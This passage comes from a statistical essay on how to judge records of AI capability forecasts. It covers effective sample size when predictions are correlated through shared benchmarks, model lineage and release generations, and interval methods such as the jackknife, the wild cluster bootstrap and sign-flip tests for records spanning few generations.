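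Even with this much data, ρ is uncertain, because the estimate of variation between questions uses only seven questions. Its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.24, which corresponds to effective sample sizes from about 250 down to 28.

ρ is low even though a single outcome decides more than a hundred results, because respondents gave very different ranges and any outcome fell inside some and outside others. The figure of 108 therefore describes how precisely the survey measures the coverage of individual respondents' intervals on questions like these. A claim about the crowd's median forecast would rest on only seven results, one per question.

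Results can also cluster by respondent, since someone who habitually gives narrow ranges will miss often. The published table does not link intervals to people, so nobody can estimate the correlation within respondents from it. The effect is probably small, because at least 149 people gave intervals, an average of at most about six each. With that average, a correlation of 0.1 would add only about 0.5 to the design effect.

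A more serious omission is variation in coverage from year to year. Estimating it takes at least two years of data, and all seven questions resolved at the end of 2025. If coverage typically varied by 10 points between years, the standard error for a claim about forecasts in general would be about 11 points, and the 906 intervals would be equivalent to 15 independent ones.

Results on different questions appear to have had common causes. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 55% to 72% on SWE-bench Verified and from 2% to about 24% on FrontierMath. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the final score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI also suggests that many respondents underestimated Cybench partly because they expected companies to avoid reporting strong hacking abilities. A similar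 belief may have contributed to their low forecasts for OpenAI's official rating of chemical and biological risk, so one mistaken belief about incentives can cause errors on questions about quite different abilities.

The OSWorld outcome also changed after publication, from 66.3% to 72.6%. Epoch AI updated the main table, but the old score still appears in the appendix, which contains the coverage figures. A revision like this can change many results at once, because every interval whose upper end falls between the two scores turns from a hit into a miss. If it lowered OSWorld's coverage to 70%, for example, overall coverage would fall by 2.2 points, more than the standard error under independence. A July update to the benchmark also altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web data.

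### Why benchmark predictions move together

Five of the seven survey questions concerned benchmarks, and models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Researchers often summarise this pattern as a single factor of general capability, much as psychologists use a general factor to describe human test scores. The share of variation that the factor explains depends on the data:

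- *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the share at 79% in a recent set of frontier models.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds almost 70%, but also two smaller factors that exceed what random data would produce.
- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds only about half in the raw data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

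Studies also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a framework for evaluating AI systems, reports that earlier studies found one, two or three. It attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models studied and to sets of benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task. Still, all four shares in the list are large enough that it is unsafe to count benchmarks as separate trials.

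A forecaster may also create the dependence by deriving many predictions from one. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, reviewed those forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, whereas the survey's median forecast was too low on four of the five. For 2026, Cotra forecast an Epoch Capabilities Index of 169. For any of the 37 benchmarks then in the index that was still far from its maximum score, Cotra's forecast was the score that an index of 169 implied. These predictions may be recorded as many separate entries, but an error in the index forecast would affect them all.

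### Counting benchmarks with eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix offer a way to express the overlap as an effective number of benchmarks. The matrix for M benchmarks has M eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_M, which add up to M. Each is the amount of variance along one of M uncorrelated directions in the scores, and dividing it by M gives that direction's share of the total. The effective number is

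M_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and M_eff is M. If they are perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue is M, the rest are zero, and M_eff is 1.

In *One Capability or Many?*, the first eigenvalue is 9.53 and accounts for 79.4% of the variance, which implies 12 benchmarks. The other 11 eigenvalues add up to 2.47, and any split of that total within the limits the paper reports gives an M_eff between 1.5 and 1.6. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyses 19 models on five benchmarks and finds that the first two components account for 90% and 7% of the variance, so M_eff is about 1.2.

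When a study reports only the first share, s, the effective number of benchmarks is at most 1/s². That limit is about two when the share is 70% and four when it is 50%.

M_eff is closely related to the design effect. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries in the correlation matrix, so

M_eff = M / [1 + (M − 1) × (mean squared correlation)].

This is the formula for effective sample size with the correlations squared. Squaring makes a correlation between 0 and 1 smaller, so M_eff is usually larger than the effective sample size of an average. For the 12 benchmarks above, the average score is only as precise as an average of about 1.3 independent scores. M_eff describes how many directions the scores vary in, while the design effect is the better guide to the precision of a hit rate.

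Both numbers can exaggerate the overlap among predictions. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that benchmarks look more correlated when their results span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A forecaster predicting the next model already expects it to beat models from three years ago, so forecast errors are probably less correlated than the scores.

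Converting scores into hits and misses also weakens the correlation. If two scores are normally distributed with correlation r, and each prediction has an even chance of being right, the correlation between hits is (2/π) × arcsin r. A correlation of 0.73 between scores becomes about 0.5 between hits, so ten benchmark predictions about one generation count as slightly fewer than two independent trials. If we assume that a capable forecaster can anticipate 80% of the variance in the common factor, the correlation between errors falls to 0.35 and the correlation between hits to 0.23, so the ten predictions count as slightly more than three trials.

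Low correlations between particular benchmarks may also be unreliable, because some may be based on very few models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, which would make the pair attractive to a forecaster who wants separate trials. However, the paper accepts pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, the 95% interval around 0.04 would run from −0.87 to 0.89.

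### Choosing between forecasters when events are correlated

Many people use prediction records to decide whom to trust, and when events are correlated, this is harder than estimating a hit rate. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which all events have the same probability, which is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. Before anyone knows which it is, the right forecast for every event is 1/2. Yet either a competitor who always says 1/4 or one who always says 3/4 will end up looking better than one who always says 1/2, and adding more events does not fix this.

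The same could happen with AI predictions if each prediction about a generation had a 3/4 chance of coming true after a successful training run and a 1/4 chance after a disappointing one. Under the squared-error score, where lower is better, a forecaster who always says 1/2 scores 0.25. In a good generation, a forecaster who always says 3/4 averages 0.19 and one who always says 1/4 averages 0.44. In a bad generation, these two scores are swapped. Over many generations, both forecasters average 0.31, which is worse than 0.25. But after one generation with many predictions, one of them is almost certain to be ahead of the forecaster who says 1/2, and after three generations, this is still true about a quarter of the time.

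In this example ρ is 0.25, so one generation provides at most four effective trials. Frongillo and colleagues nevertheless describe such a set as having only one underlying event, the choice of probability. The effective sample size correctly describes the precision of the hit rate but overstates how well a single generation can distinguish these forecasters.

Frongillo and colleagues describe milder dependence with *block correlation*, which they define by two numbers, b and c. Each event has a block of at most b events, including itself, that may influence it to any degree. Learning the results of all events outside the block changes the event's probability by less than c. For AI predictions, the natural block is a generation, so b is the largest number of predictions about any one generation, and c limits the dependence between generations.

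They study a contest that picks its winner at random, with chances that rise steeply with each forecaster's score, to discourage competitors from exaggerating their forecasts. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the winner's accuracy is within ε of the best among N forecasters if the number of events is at least

400 b² ln(8N/δ) / ε²,

and if c is no more than ε/20. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average squared gap between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities.

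For ten forecasters, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the formula requires about 295,000 events even if all are independent. With blocks of ten, it requires 100 times as many. No record of AI predictions is close to this size, but the formula covers the worst case, and a much smaller record may be enough. In the simplest case, where blocks are separate and the events within each always agree, m events in blocks of b amount to m/b independent ones, so blocks of ten require only ten times as many events. The square in the formula covers less regular patterns, such as overlapping blocks, and Frongillo and colleagues do not know to what extent their condition is necessary.

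The condition on c may be the harder one for AI predictions to meet, because it is very strict for models whose developers reuse data and training methods. With an ε of 0.1, c can be at most 0.005, so learning every result about the other generations must not shift the probability of a prediction by more than half a percentage point.

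## Tracing shared lineage between generations and developers

The design effect treats each generation as independent, but successive models from one developer have much in common, and so do models from rival developers. If a forecaster's errors on two generations tend to go in the same direction, those generations count as fewer than two independent trials. *Lineage* is the descent of one model from another through shared weights, data, training recipe or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

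### What models can share

The most closely related models share base weights, so they can all inherit any peculiarity of the base model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report that two of Meta's Llama models pick the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. One of the two handles images and appears to build on a close relative of the other.

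Models pretrained separately can still learn from much of the same text and so have the same gaps in their knowledge. They can also share a recipe, meaning the sequence of training methods and the effort spent on each. A recipe can spread without developers sharing weights or data. If several developers lengthen the same stage of training in the same year, a forecaster who did not expect it will be wrong about all their models.

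Distillation can link companies that otherwise have little to do with each other. For example, DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text generated by DeepSeek's R1. The resulting model has a parent from each company, which a family tree with only one parent per model cannot show.

Using the same grader also links models' results, even when the models have no common ancestry. Kim and colleagues used language models to grade other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and the effect was often largest for models from the judge's own developer. Grading a whole record with one model could therefore produce errors in the same direction for all that model's relatives.

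In linguistics, *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) gives a similar list of reasons why two languages resemble each other: inheritance from a common ancestor, borrowing between neighbours, and similar development in similar surroundings. Distillation resembles borrowing, and developers who compete on the same benchmarks work in similar surroundings. Linguists also worry that contact has turned the whole world into a single area for some features, which would leave no independent cases. A training method that every leading developer adopts could have the same effect.

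### What outsiders can find out about ancestry

Publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often name the base model. For closed models, outsiders mostly have to guess. Kim and colleagues could identify the base architecture of the models on one open leaderboard, but not consistently for two other sets that included many proprietary models. The belief that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were built on the same base model is one such guess. Version numbers don't reliably show whether models share a base, since a developer can give a new number to a lightly retrained model or keep the old series name for a new pretraining run.

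Models' outputs provide some evidence of shared lineage. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations. The researchers gave each model the beginnings of 128 lines of text, sampled 32 continuations of each, and measured how often two models continued in the same way. They then used a standard algorithm to build a tree from the resulting distances between models. For five models of the Mistral family, whose ancestry is public, the tree had the correct branching order. Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, but they warn that the distances for closed models are slightly biased.

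Such a tree can support a guess that models share weights but can't prove it, because distillation and common training data also make outputs alike. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, yet found that the two gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Listing these models under separate developers in a ledger would suggest two trials where there may be only one.

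### Evidence from shared mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard has 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm has 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both had missed, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. On Helm, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

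They then used regression to estimate which features of a pair go with more agreement:

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row is the sum of three of the regression's coefficients. On Helm, high accuracy has about six times the effect of a common developer, so frontier models from rival companies may be more alike than their separate origins suggest. The standard errors on these effects are mostly 0.5 points or less, but they may be too small because the pairs are clustered too. Each of the 349 models appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs.

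Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for effective sample size directly to language models. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli marked each model's verdicts as right or wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of models. The average was 0.391, so

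n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With that average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

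Two other sets of sentences gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and a task of choosing the better of two responses gave 2.0. Difficult items explain only part of the dependence. When Kohli shuffled the errors among items of similar difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06. The 95% interval for the main result, 2.07 to 2.31, comes from resampling the items while keeping the same nine judges, so a panel of nine different models could fall well outside it.

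*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, November 2026) casts doubt on how much family membership matters. The study asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and measured their errors in powers of ten. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91. For answers from different models the correlation was 0.59, so 30 such answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

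This contradicts Kim and colleagues less than it seems to. Fifteen models form only 105 pairs, and an effect of a few points would be hard to detect among them. The models were also small, with at most 72 billion parameters. In all three studies, however, models with no known family connection have strongly correlated errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič list three possible causes, which are knowledge learned from similar text, the design of the questions and mistakes in the answer key. They found likely mistakes in 5.5% of the answers, too few to be the main cause.

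Correlated answers are only a proxy for correlated errors in predictions about models. Suppose two models miss the same 200 questions out of 1,000. A forecaster who predicted a score of 80% for both is right twice, and would have been equally right if each model had missed a different 200. Two models could also make unrelated mistakes and still both score ten points above the forecast because their developers adopted the same new method. The studies measure whether models fail on the same items, but the effective sample size of a prediction record depends on whether whole generations deviate from the forecast together. The studies' figures are a reasonable starting point for a range of assumptions about that second correlation, but they are not estimates of it.

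### From a family tree to an effective number

Other fields have dealt with common ancestry for much longer. Macklin-Cordes and Round trace the problem to Francis Galton, who objected in 1889 that societies in cross-cultural comparisons were not independent because they had inherited and copied one another's customs. In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed that species are not independent either, because they descend from one another along a branching tree. Tests that assume independence therefore exaggerate the significance of patterns among species.

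Biologists at first tried to select species distant enough to count as independent, and many linguists still choose languages this way. This selection discards most of the data and never quite removes the dependence. Biologists later kept all the species and included the evolutionary tree in their calculations.

*Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation* (Ané, 2008) describes the usual model, in which a trait drifts at random along each branch of the evolutionary tree. When a branch splits, both new branches start from the same value and then drift separately. The covariance between two species is proportional to the length of the path they share from the root. If every species is the same distance from the root, their correlation is the shared length divided by that distance.

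The same approach works for AI models, if branch lengths represent how much of a forecaster's error has a common source. Suppose a developer, A, has released three models, two of them (A1 and A2) on one base model and the third (A3) on another. A rival developer has released model B. Let every path from the root have length 1. All four models share the first 0.2, which stands for data and methods common to the industry. A's three models share a further 0.2, and A1 and A2 share another 0.4 through their base model. The correlation matrix R is then:

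| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

For a plain average of n results with equal variance σ², the variance is σ² times the sum of all the entries in R, divided by n². Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives

n_eff = n² / (1ᵀR1),

where **1** is a column of ones and 1ᵀR1 is simply the sum of the entries. Here the entries add up to 8.4, so the four models count as 16/8.4, or 1.9, independent ones.

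A weighted average can do slightly better by giving less weight to near-duplicates. The best possible weighting has

n_eff = 1ᵀR⁻¹1,

a formula that Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, credits to Ané. To calculate it, solve the equations Rw = 1 for the weights w and add them up. The total is 2.0. As shares of that total, A1 and A2 get 17% each, A3 gets 29% and B gets 37%.

Reweighting raises the effective sample size only slightly, and the choice of the next model matters more. A third model on the same base as A1 and A2 would lower the plain figure from 1.9 to 1.8, because it would give that base more influence over the average. The best weighted figure would rise only from 2.01 to 2.03. A model from a second rival, correlated at 0.2 with each of the others, would raise the plain figure to 2.3 and the weighted one to 2.4.

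When models' ancestry is uncertain, analysts can calculate the effective sample size under each hypothesis. If GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base model and have correlations of 0.8, the three count as 1.15 independent models. If they have separate bases and correlations of 0.4, they count as 1.67. Both figures are below two, so for many purposes it hardly matters which hypothesis is true, and OpenAI has not disclosed the answer.

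The correlations are a larger source of uncertainty because nobody has measured them for forecast errors. Halving every correlation in the four-model example raises the plain figure to 2.6. Increasing the correlations to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 lowers it to 1.4.

The agreement rates from Kim and colleagues suggest that agreement varies less with shared lineage than in the example. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures agree on about 40% of the questions both get wrong. Subtracting the 13% expected by chance and dividing by the remaining 87% gives 0.31. The same calculation gives 0.39 for models with the same developer and 0.47 for models with the same developer and architecture. If these values replace 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in the matrix, n_eff is again 1.9, because the lower values for related models offset the higher value for unrelated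 ones.

### The limit set by what all models share

If all pairs of generations have the same correlation r, the plain average is also the best weighted average. Adding generations then has a limit, as adding predictions within a generation does, because n_eff approaches 1/r as the number of generations grows. With an r of 0.2, any number of generations counts as at most five trials, and with an r of 0.4 the limit is 2.5.

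Ané proves a more general limit for trees. If k branches leave the root, the shortest of them has length t, and the distance from the root to the tips is T, then n_eff cannot exceed kT/t. In the example with developers A and B, a single branch of length 0.2 leaves the root, so the limit is 1/0.2 = 5, the same as 1/r.

Ané reports that 25 plant species count as 5.54 independent ones for estimating the flower size of their common ancestor, while a separate tree of 49 mammal species has an effective sample size of 6.11. In both trees, 15 well-chosen species were enough to come close to the maximum effective sample size.

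One calculation can account for both levels of dependence. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions about each of A1, A2, A3 and B, with a ρ of 0.3 within each model, and assume that predictions about two different models have a correlation of ρ times the entry in R. The entries of the 40 × 40 correlation matrix then add up to 280, so n_eff is 40²/280, or 5.7. If the four models were independent, n_eff would be 10.8. However many predictions the forecaster makes about these models, n_eff cannot exceed the effective number of models divided by ρ, which is 1.9/0.3, or about 6.3.

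Bartoszek warns that 1ᵀR⁻¹1 measures only the information about a mean, and proposes another measure based on the share of each result that cannot be predicted from the others. For the four models, those shares are 0.35 each for A1 and A2, 0.81 for A3 and 0.94 for B. Multiplying their sum by (n − 1)/n and adding one gives 2.8. This higher number is better for judging how much distinct behaviour the record covers, but 1.9 or 2.0 is still the right figure for a claim about a forecaster's overall hit rate.

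Climate science offers a closer parallel, because research centres copy parts of one another's model code. In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), Pennell and Reichler compared how 24 models simulated the climate of the twentieth century. They found that the effective number of models was much smaller than 24, and that similarities were not limited to models from the same centre. Knutti and colleagues have since used climate models' output to draw family trees, in which models with common code tend to sit close together. Similarly, language models from different developers do not necessarily provide independent evidence.

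### Generations in sequence

The matrix for A and B ignores dates, but a developer's latest model usually has more in common with its predecessor than with a model from three years ago. First-order autocorrelation is the simplest way to describe this. Each generation has a correlation of φ with the one before it, φ² with the one before that, and so on. Entering these values in R gives, for the best weighted average,

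n_eff = [n − (n − 2)φ] / (1 + φ).

Five generations with a φ of 0.5 are equivalent to 2.3 independent generations when weighted optimally, and to 2.2 when simply averaged. Many textbooks use the approximation n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ), which is accurate for long series but gives only 1.7 for these five generations.

Under this pattern, the effective sample size has no fixed ceiling. Each further generation adds (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) of a trial, or a third of one when φ is 0.5. This assumes that the correlation depends on the number of generations and not on the time between them. If the correlation instead halves every six months, five releases at six-month intervals over two years again count as 2.3 trials. Any number of extra releases within those two years can raise the total only to 2.4, so more frequent releases would add little information.

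This matters for forecasts that extend a trend. The best-known trend in AI is METR's series of time horizons, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced with 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. The horizon at 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months. METR calculates each model's horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long a task takes people. According to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, it then uses ordinary least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against release dates.

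In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the series using a larger set of 228 tasks. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models, 11 of which had been state of the art. For models released since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

That interval comes from a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times from random resamples of the data. METR resamples families of tasks, then tasks within them, then individual attempts, but it does not resample models. The interval therefore shows how much the doubling time might change if the same models were tested on different tasks. Abadie and colleagues' reasoning implies that the unit for a claim about future models should be the model or generation, and this series has at most 14 models, several of them closely related.

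The doubling time depends on the period chosen. It is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Both 196 and 89 lie outside the interval of 107 to 161 days. Either progress has accelerated or the models stay above or below a steady trend for long stretches, and with so few generations it is difficult to tell which.

A wrong slope causes errors in the same direction for every later model. If a forecaster extends the trend with a doubling time of 196 days when the true figure is 131, horizons will be about 1.9 times as long as forecast after one year and 3.6 times as long after two. Ten models released in those two years may add ten misses to the record, all from one mistake about the slope. A forecaster who chose the right slope would get ten hits, and those would be no more independent.

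Someone who fits a line by ordinary least squares and uses its standard interval assumes instead that each model's deviation from the line is independent of the others. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses this method on 32 models evaluated by METR and finds a doubling time of 6.8 months at an 80% success rate, with an interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months. If the deviations of neighbouring models have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the slope is roughly three times as large, the interval widens to about 5.5 to 8.8 months, and the 32 models are equivalent to about 11 independent ones.

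ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human completion times that METR uses to rate its tasks. A systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all horizons by the same number does not change how fast they grow. This shared error therefore strongly affects predictions of a particular horizon but mostly not predictions of the growth rate. The growth rate may still be affected if METR hired stronger people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

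The difficulty scale is uneven, which can produce runs of errors in the same direction. Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* to examine how human completion time relates to difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models of similar ability are on the same part of the scale, so several in a row could appear to improve quickly, and the next several slowly, even if the underlying rate of progress never changed.

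METR's method may also miss some of this dependence. In a March note, METR (2026) describes running a bootstrap separately for each language model. This is fine for one model's interval, but all the models attempt the same tasks, so an unrepresentative group of long tasks would distort the horizons of all the strongest models together. Using the same resampled tasks for every model would preserve that connection when estimating a trend from the horizons.

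More recent entries have added fewer independent trials than their number suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists eight additions between February and May 2026. They come from only three developers, and four of the eight belong to OpenAI's GPT-5 series. METR cautions against treating the list as complete, since it has limited capacity and skips some releases.

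A prediction based on this trend can start to look wrong within months. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied a little under 20. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the forecast already seemed much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

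Even a clear miss may be hard to score. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Cotra's forecast is above that limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, also report that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure. A generation whose results nobody can measure well counts as less than one trial, regardless of its lineage.

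## Drawing intervals from three to six generations

The usual interval around a clustered hit rate is unreliable when a record covers only three to six generations. It uses the cluster-robust standard error. To calculate this, the analyst subtracts the overall hit rate from each result (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss), adds up the differences within each generation, squares each generation's total, and sums the squares. Taking the square root of that sum and dividing by the number of predictions gives the standard error. With many generations, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed hit rate contains the true hit rate about 95% of the time.

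With few generations, this standard error is too small on average because it measures each generation's distance from the record's own hit rate, which is partly determined by that generation's results. For G generations of equal size, the estimated variance averages (G − 1)/G of the true variance, or two-thirds of it when G is three. Multiplying by G/(G − 1) removes this bias but leaves the estimate very noisy. A standard deviation calculated from three normally distributed values is less than half the true one 22% of the time, and the multiplier of 1.96 does not account for that. With three generations, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 81% of the time with the bias correction and 75% without it.

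Collecting more predictions about the same generations does not solve this. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) notes that no estimator of the variance between clusters is consistent when the number of clusters is fixed.

In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) measured the problem by simulating data in groups of 30. They tested a true hypothesis about a regression coefficient, using a test that should wrongly reject it 5% of the time. With five groups, the test rejected it 43% of the time using ordinary standard errors and 20% using cluster-robust ones. With cluster-robust errors, the rate was still 13% for ten groups and 7% for 30 groups. For panels of 11 to 20 language models, Didenko and colleagues put the false rejection rate at 8% to 12%.

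MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) argue in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that no fixed number of clusters is always enough, though researchers often treat about 50 as sufficient. Depending on the data, the usual method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters or fail with 200. It often fails because the clusters are very unequal in size. When one cluster holds half the data, the false rejection rate approaches 50% even with 201 clusters. A prediction record has the same weakness if one heavily studied model supplies half the predictions, and it has far fewer clusters.

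### One average per generation

The simplest remedy is to compute one hit rate per generation and treat those few rates as the data. The interval is their mean plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation divided by √G, where G is the number of generations. The multiple comes from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for error in the estimated standard deviation.

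| Generations | Multiplier for a 95% interval | Half-width, in standard deviations | Coverage if the multiplier is 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 81% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 86% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 88% |
| 6 | 2.57 | 1.05 | 89% |

The earlier record with 9, 8 and 4 hits out of ten has generation averages of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.7, a standard deviation of 0.26 and a standard error of 0.15. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval runs from 40% to 100%. With 4.30, it runs from 4% to 136%, which excludes almost no possible hit rate. A fourth generation with a similar spread would narrow the interval by more than a third.

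This method assumes that the generation averages are independent and roughly normal. MacKinnon and colleagues trace the method to the economists Ibragimov and Müller, who justify normality by supposing that each cluster contains many results that are only weakly related, which makes their average roughly normal. They object that this rules out even the simplest model of clustering, in which everything in a cluster shares one common shock. Averaging ten predictions about a model does not smooth out a surprise that affects all ten. The t interval is still valid if the surprises are roughly normal across generations, but three generations are too few to show whether they are.

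Shared lineage also makes the interval too narrow, because variation that related generations share does not show up in the spread among them. If three generation averages have a pairwise correlation of 0.4, the true variance of their mean is three times the estimate, and the 95% interval contains the true value only 87% of the time.

### Leaving out one generation at a time

Another option, the cluster jackknife, is to recalculate the hit rate without each generation in turn and see how much it changes. The variance is (G − 1)/G times the sum of the squared changes. For the record above, the three recalculated rates are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.85, and the standard error is again 0.15. When generations are of equal size, the jackknife always gives the same standard error for a plain hit rate as the method of one average per generation.

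The jackknife is more useful when generations differ in size. Suppose the third generation had 40 predictions and 16 hits, which is still 40%. The overall hit rate is 33 out of 60, or 55%. The ordinary cluster-robust standard error, with its bias correction, is 0.15, but the jackknife gives 0.25 because dropping the third generation raises the hit rate to 85%. An analyst should still use the t multiplier with either standard error.

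In the simulations with five groups, Cameron and colleagues found that a jackknife standard error cut false rejections from 20% to 9%, even with a multiplier of 1.96. MacKinnon and colleagues also consider the jackknife the most reliable of the standard formulas, though it sometimes makes intervals too wide. It can also change results when there are many clusters. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) studied how long lines of code survive in 120 software projects. Clustering by project made the intervals for 15 effects between 2.4 and 19 times as wide and left six effects statistically significant, and using the jackknife reduced that number to five.

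The recalculated hit rates are worth publishing whatever the standard error is, because they show whether the record's conclusion depends on a single generation.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

Bootstrapping a clustered record by drawing whole generations at random, with replacement, works badly when there are only three to six generations. With three, one artificial record in nine consists of the same generation three times, so it has no spread between generations.

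The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every generation and randomly flips the signs of its deviations instead. To test whether the true hit rate is 50%, the analyst calculates each result's deviation from 50%, then tosses a coin for each generation and, on tails, reverses the signs of all its deviations together. This preserves the correlation within generations. Repeating the coin tosses gives a distribution of t statistics that could have arisen if the true hit rate were 50%, and the analyst checks how extreme the observed t statistic is within that distribution.

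Cameron and colleagues found that, with five groups, this method rejected a true hypothesis 5.4% of the time, close to the intended 5%. In a second simulation based on wages in six US states, the rate was 6.7%, compared with 10.9% for ordinary cluster-robust standard errors. They did not test fewer than five groups.

Cameron and colleagues' reanalysis of a real data set shows how much the choice of method can matter with eight clusters. A 1986 tax reform extended a health insurance subsidy to self-employed Americans, and their coverage rose by 5.5 percentage points relative to that of employees. Cameron and colleagues tested whether the true effect could be 4 points, treating each of eight years as a cluster. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true effect were 4 points, was 0.043 with the normal distribution, 0.090 with a t distribution, 0.070 with the wild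 bootstrap and 0.209 when they resampled whole years.

With G generations, the coin tosses can produce only 2^G different artificial records, so three generations yield eight. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend replacing heads and tails with Webb's weights, which take six possible values. Three generations then yield 216 records, which makes the p-values less coarse, but every record is still built from the same three deviations.

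The method can also produce impossible hit rates. If the hypothesis is a true rate of 90%, a generation with a 40% hit rate deviates by −50 points, and reversing the sign gives 140%. The bootstrap works best when hit rates are near the middle of their range, but forecasters who publish their records often have rates near the top.

### Sign-flip tests

A sign-flip test uses the same idea without random draws. Lau (2025), in *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test*, sets out a general version for regressions. For generations with equal numbers of predictions, it comes down to three steps:

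1. Subtract the hypothesised hit rate from each generation's hit rate.
2. Add up the differences under every possible combination of plus and minus signs.
3. Find the share of these sums that are at least as large as the real one. This share is the one-sided p-value.

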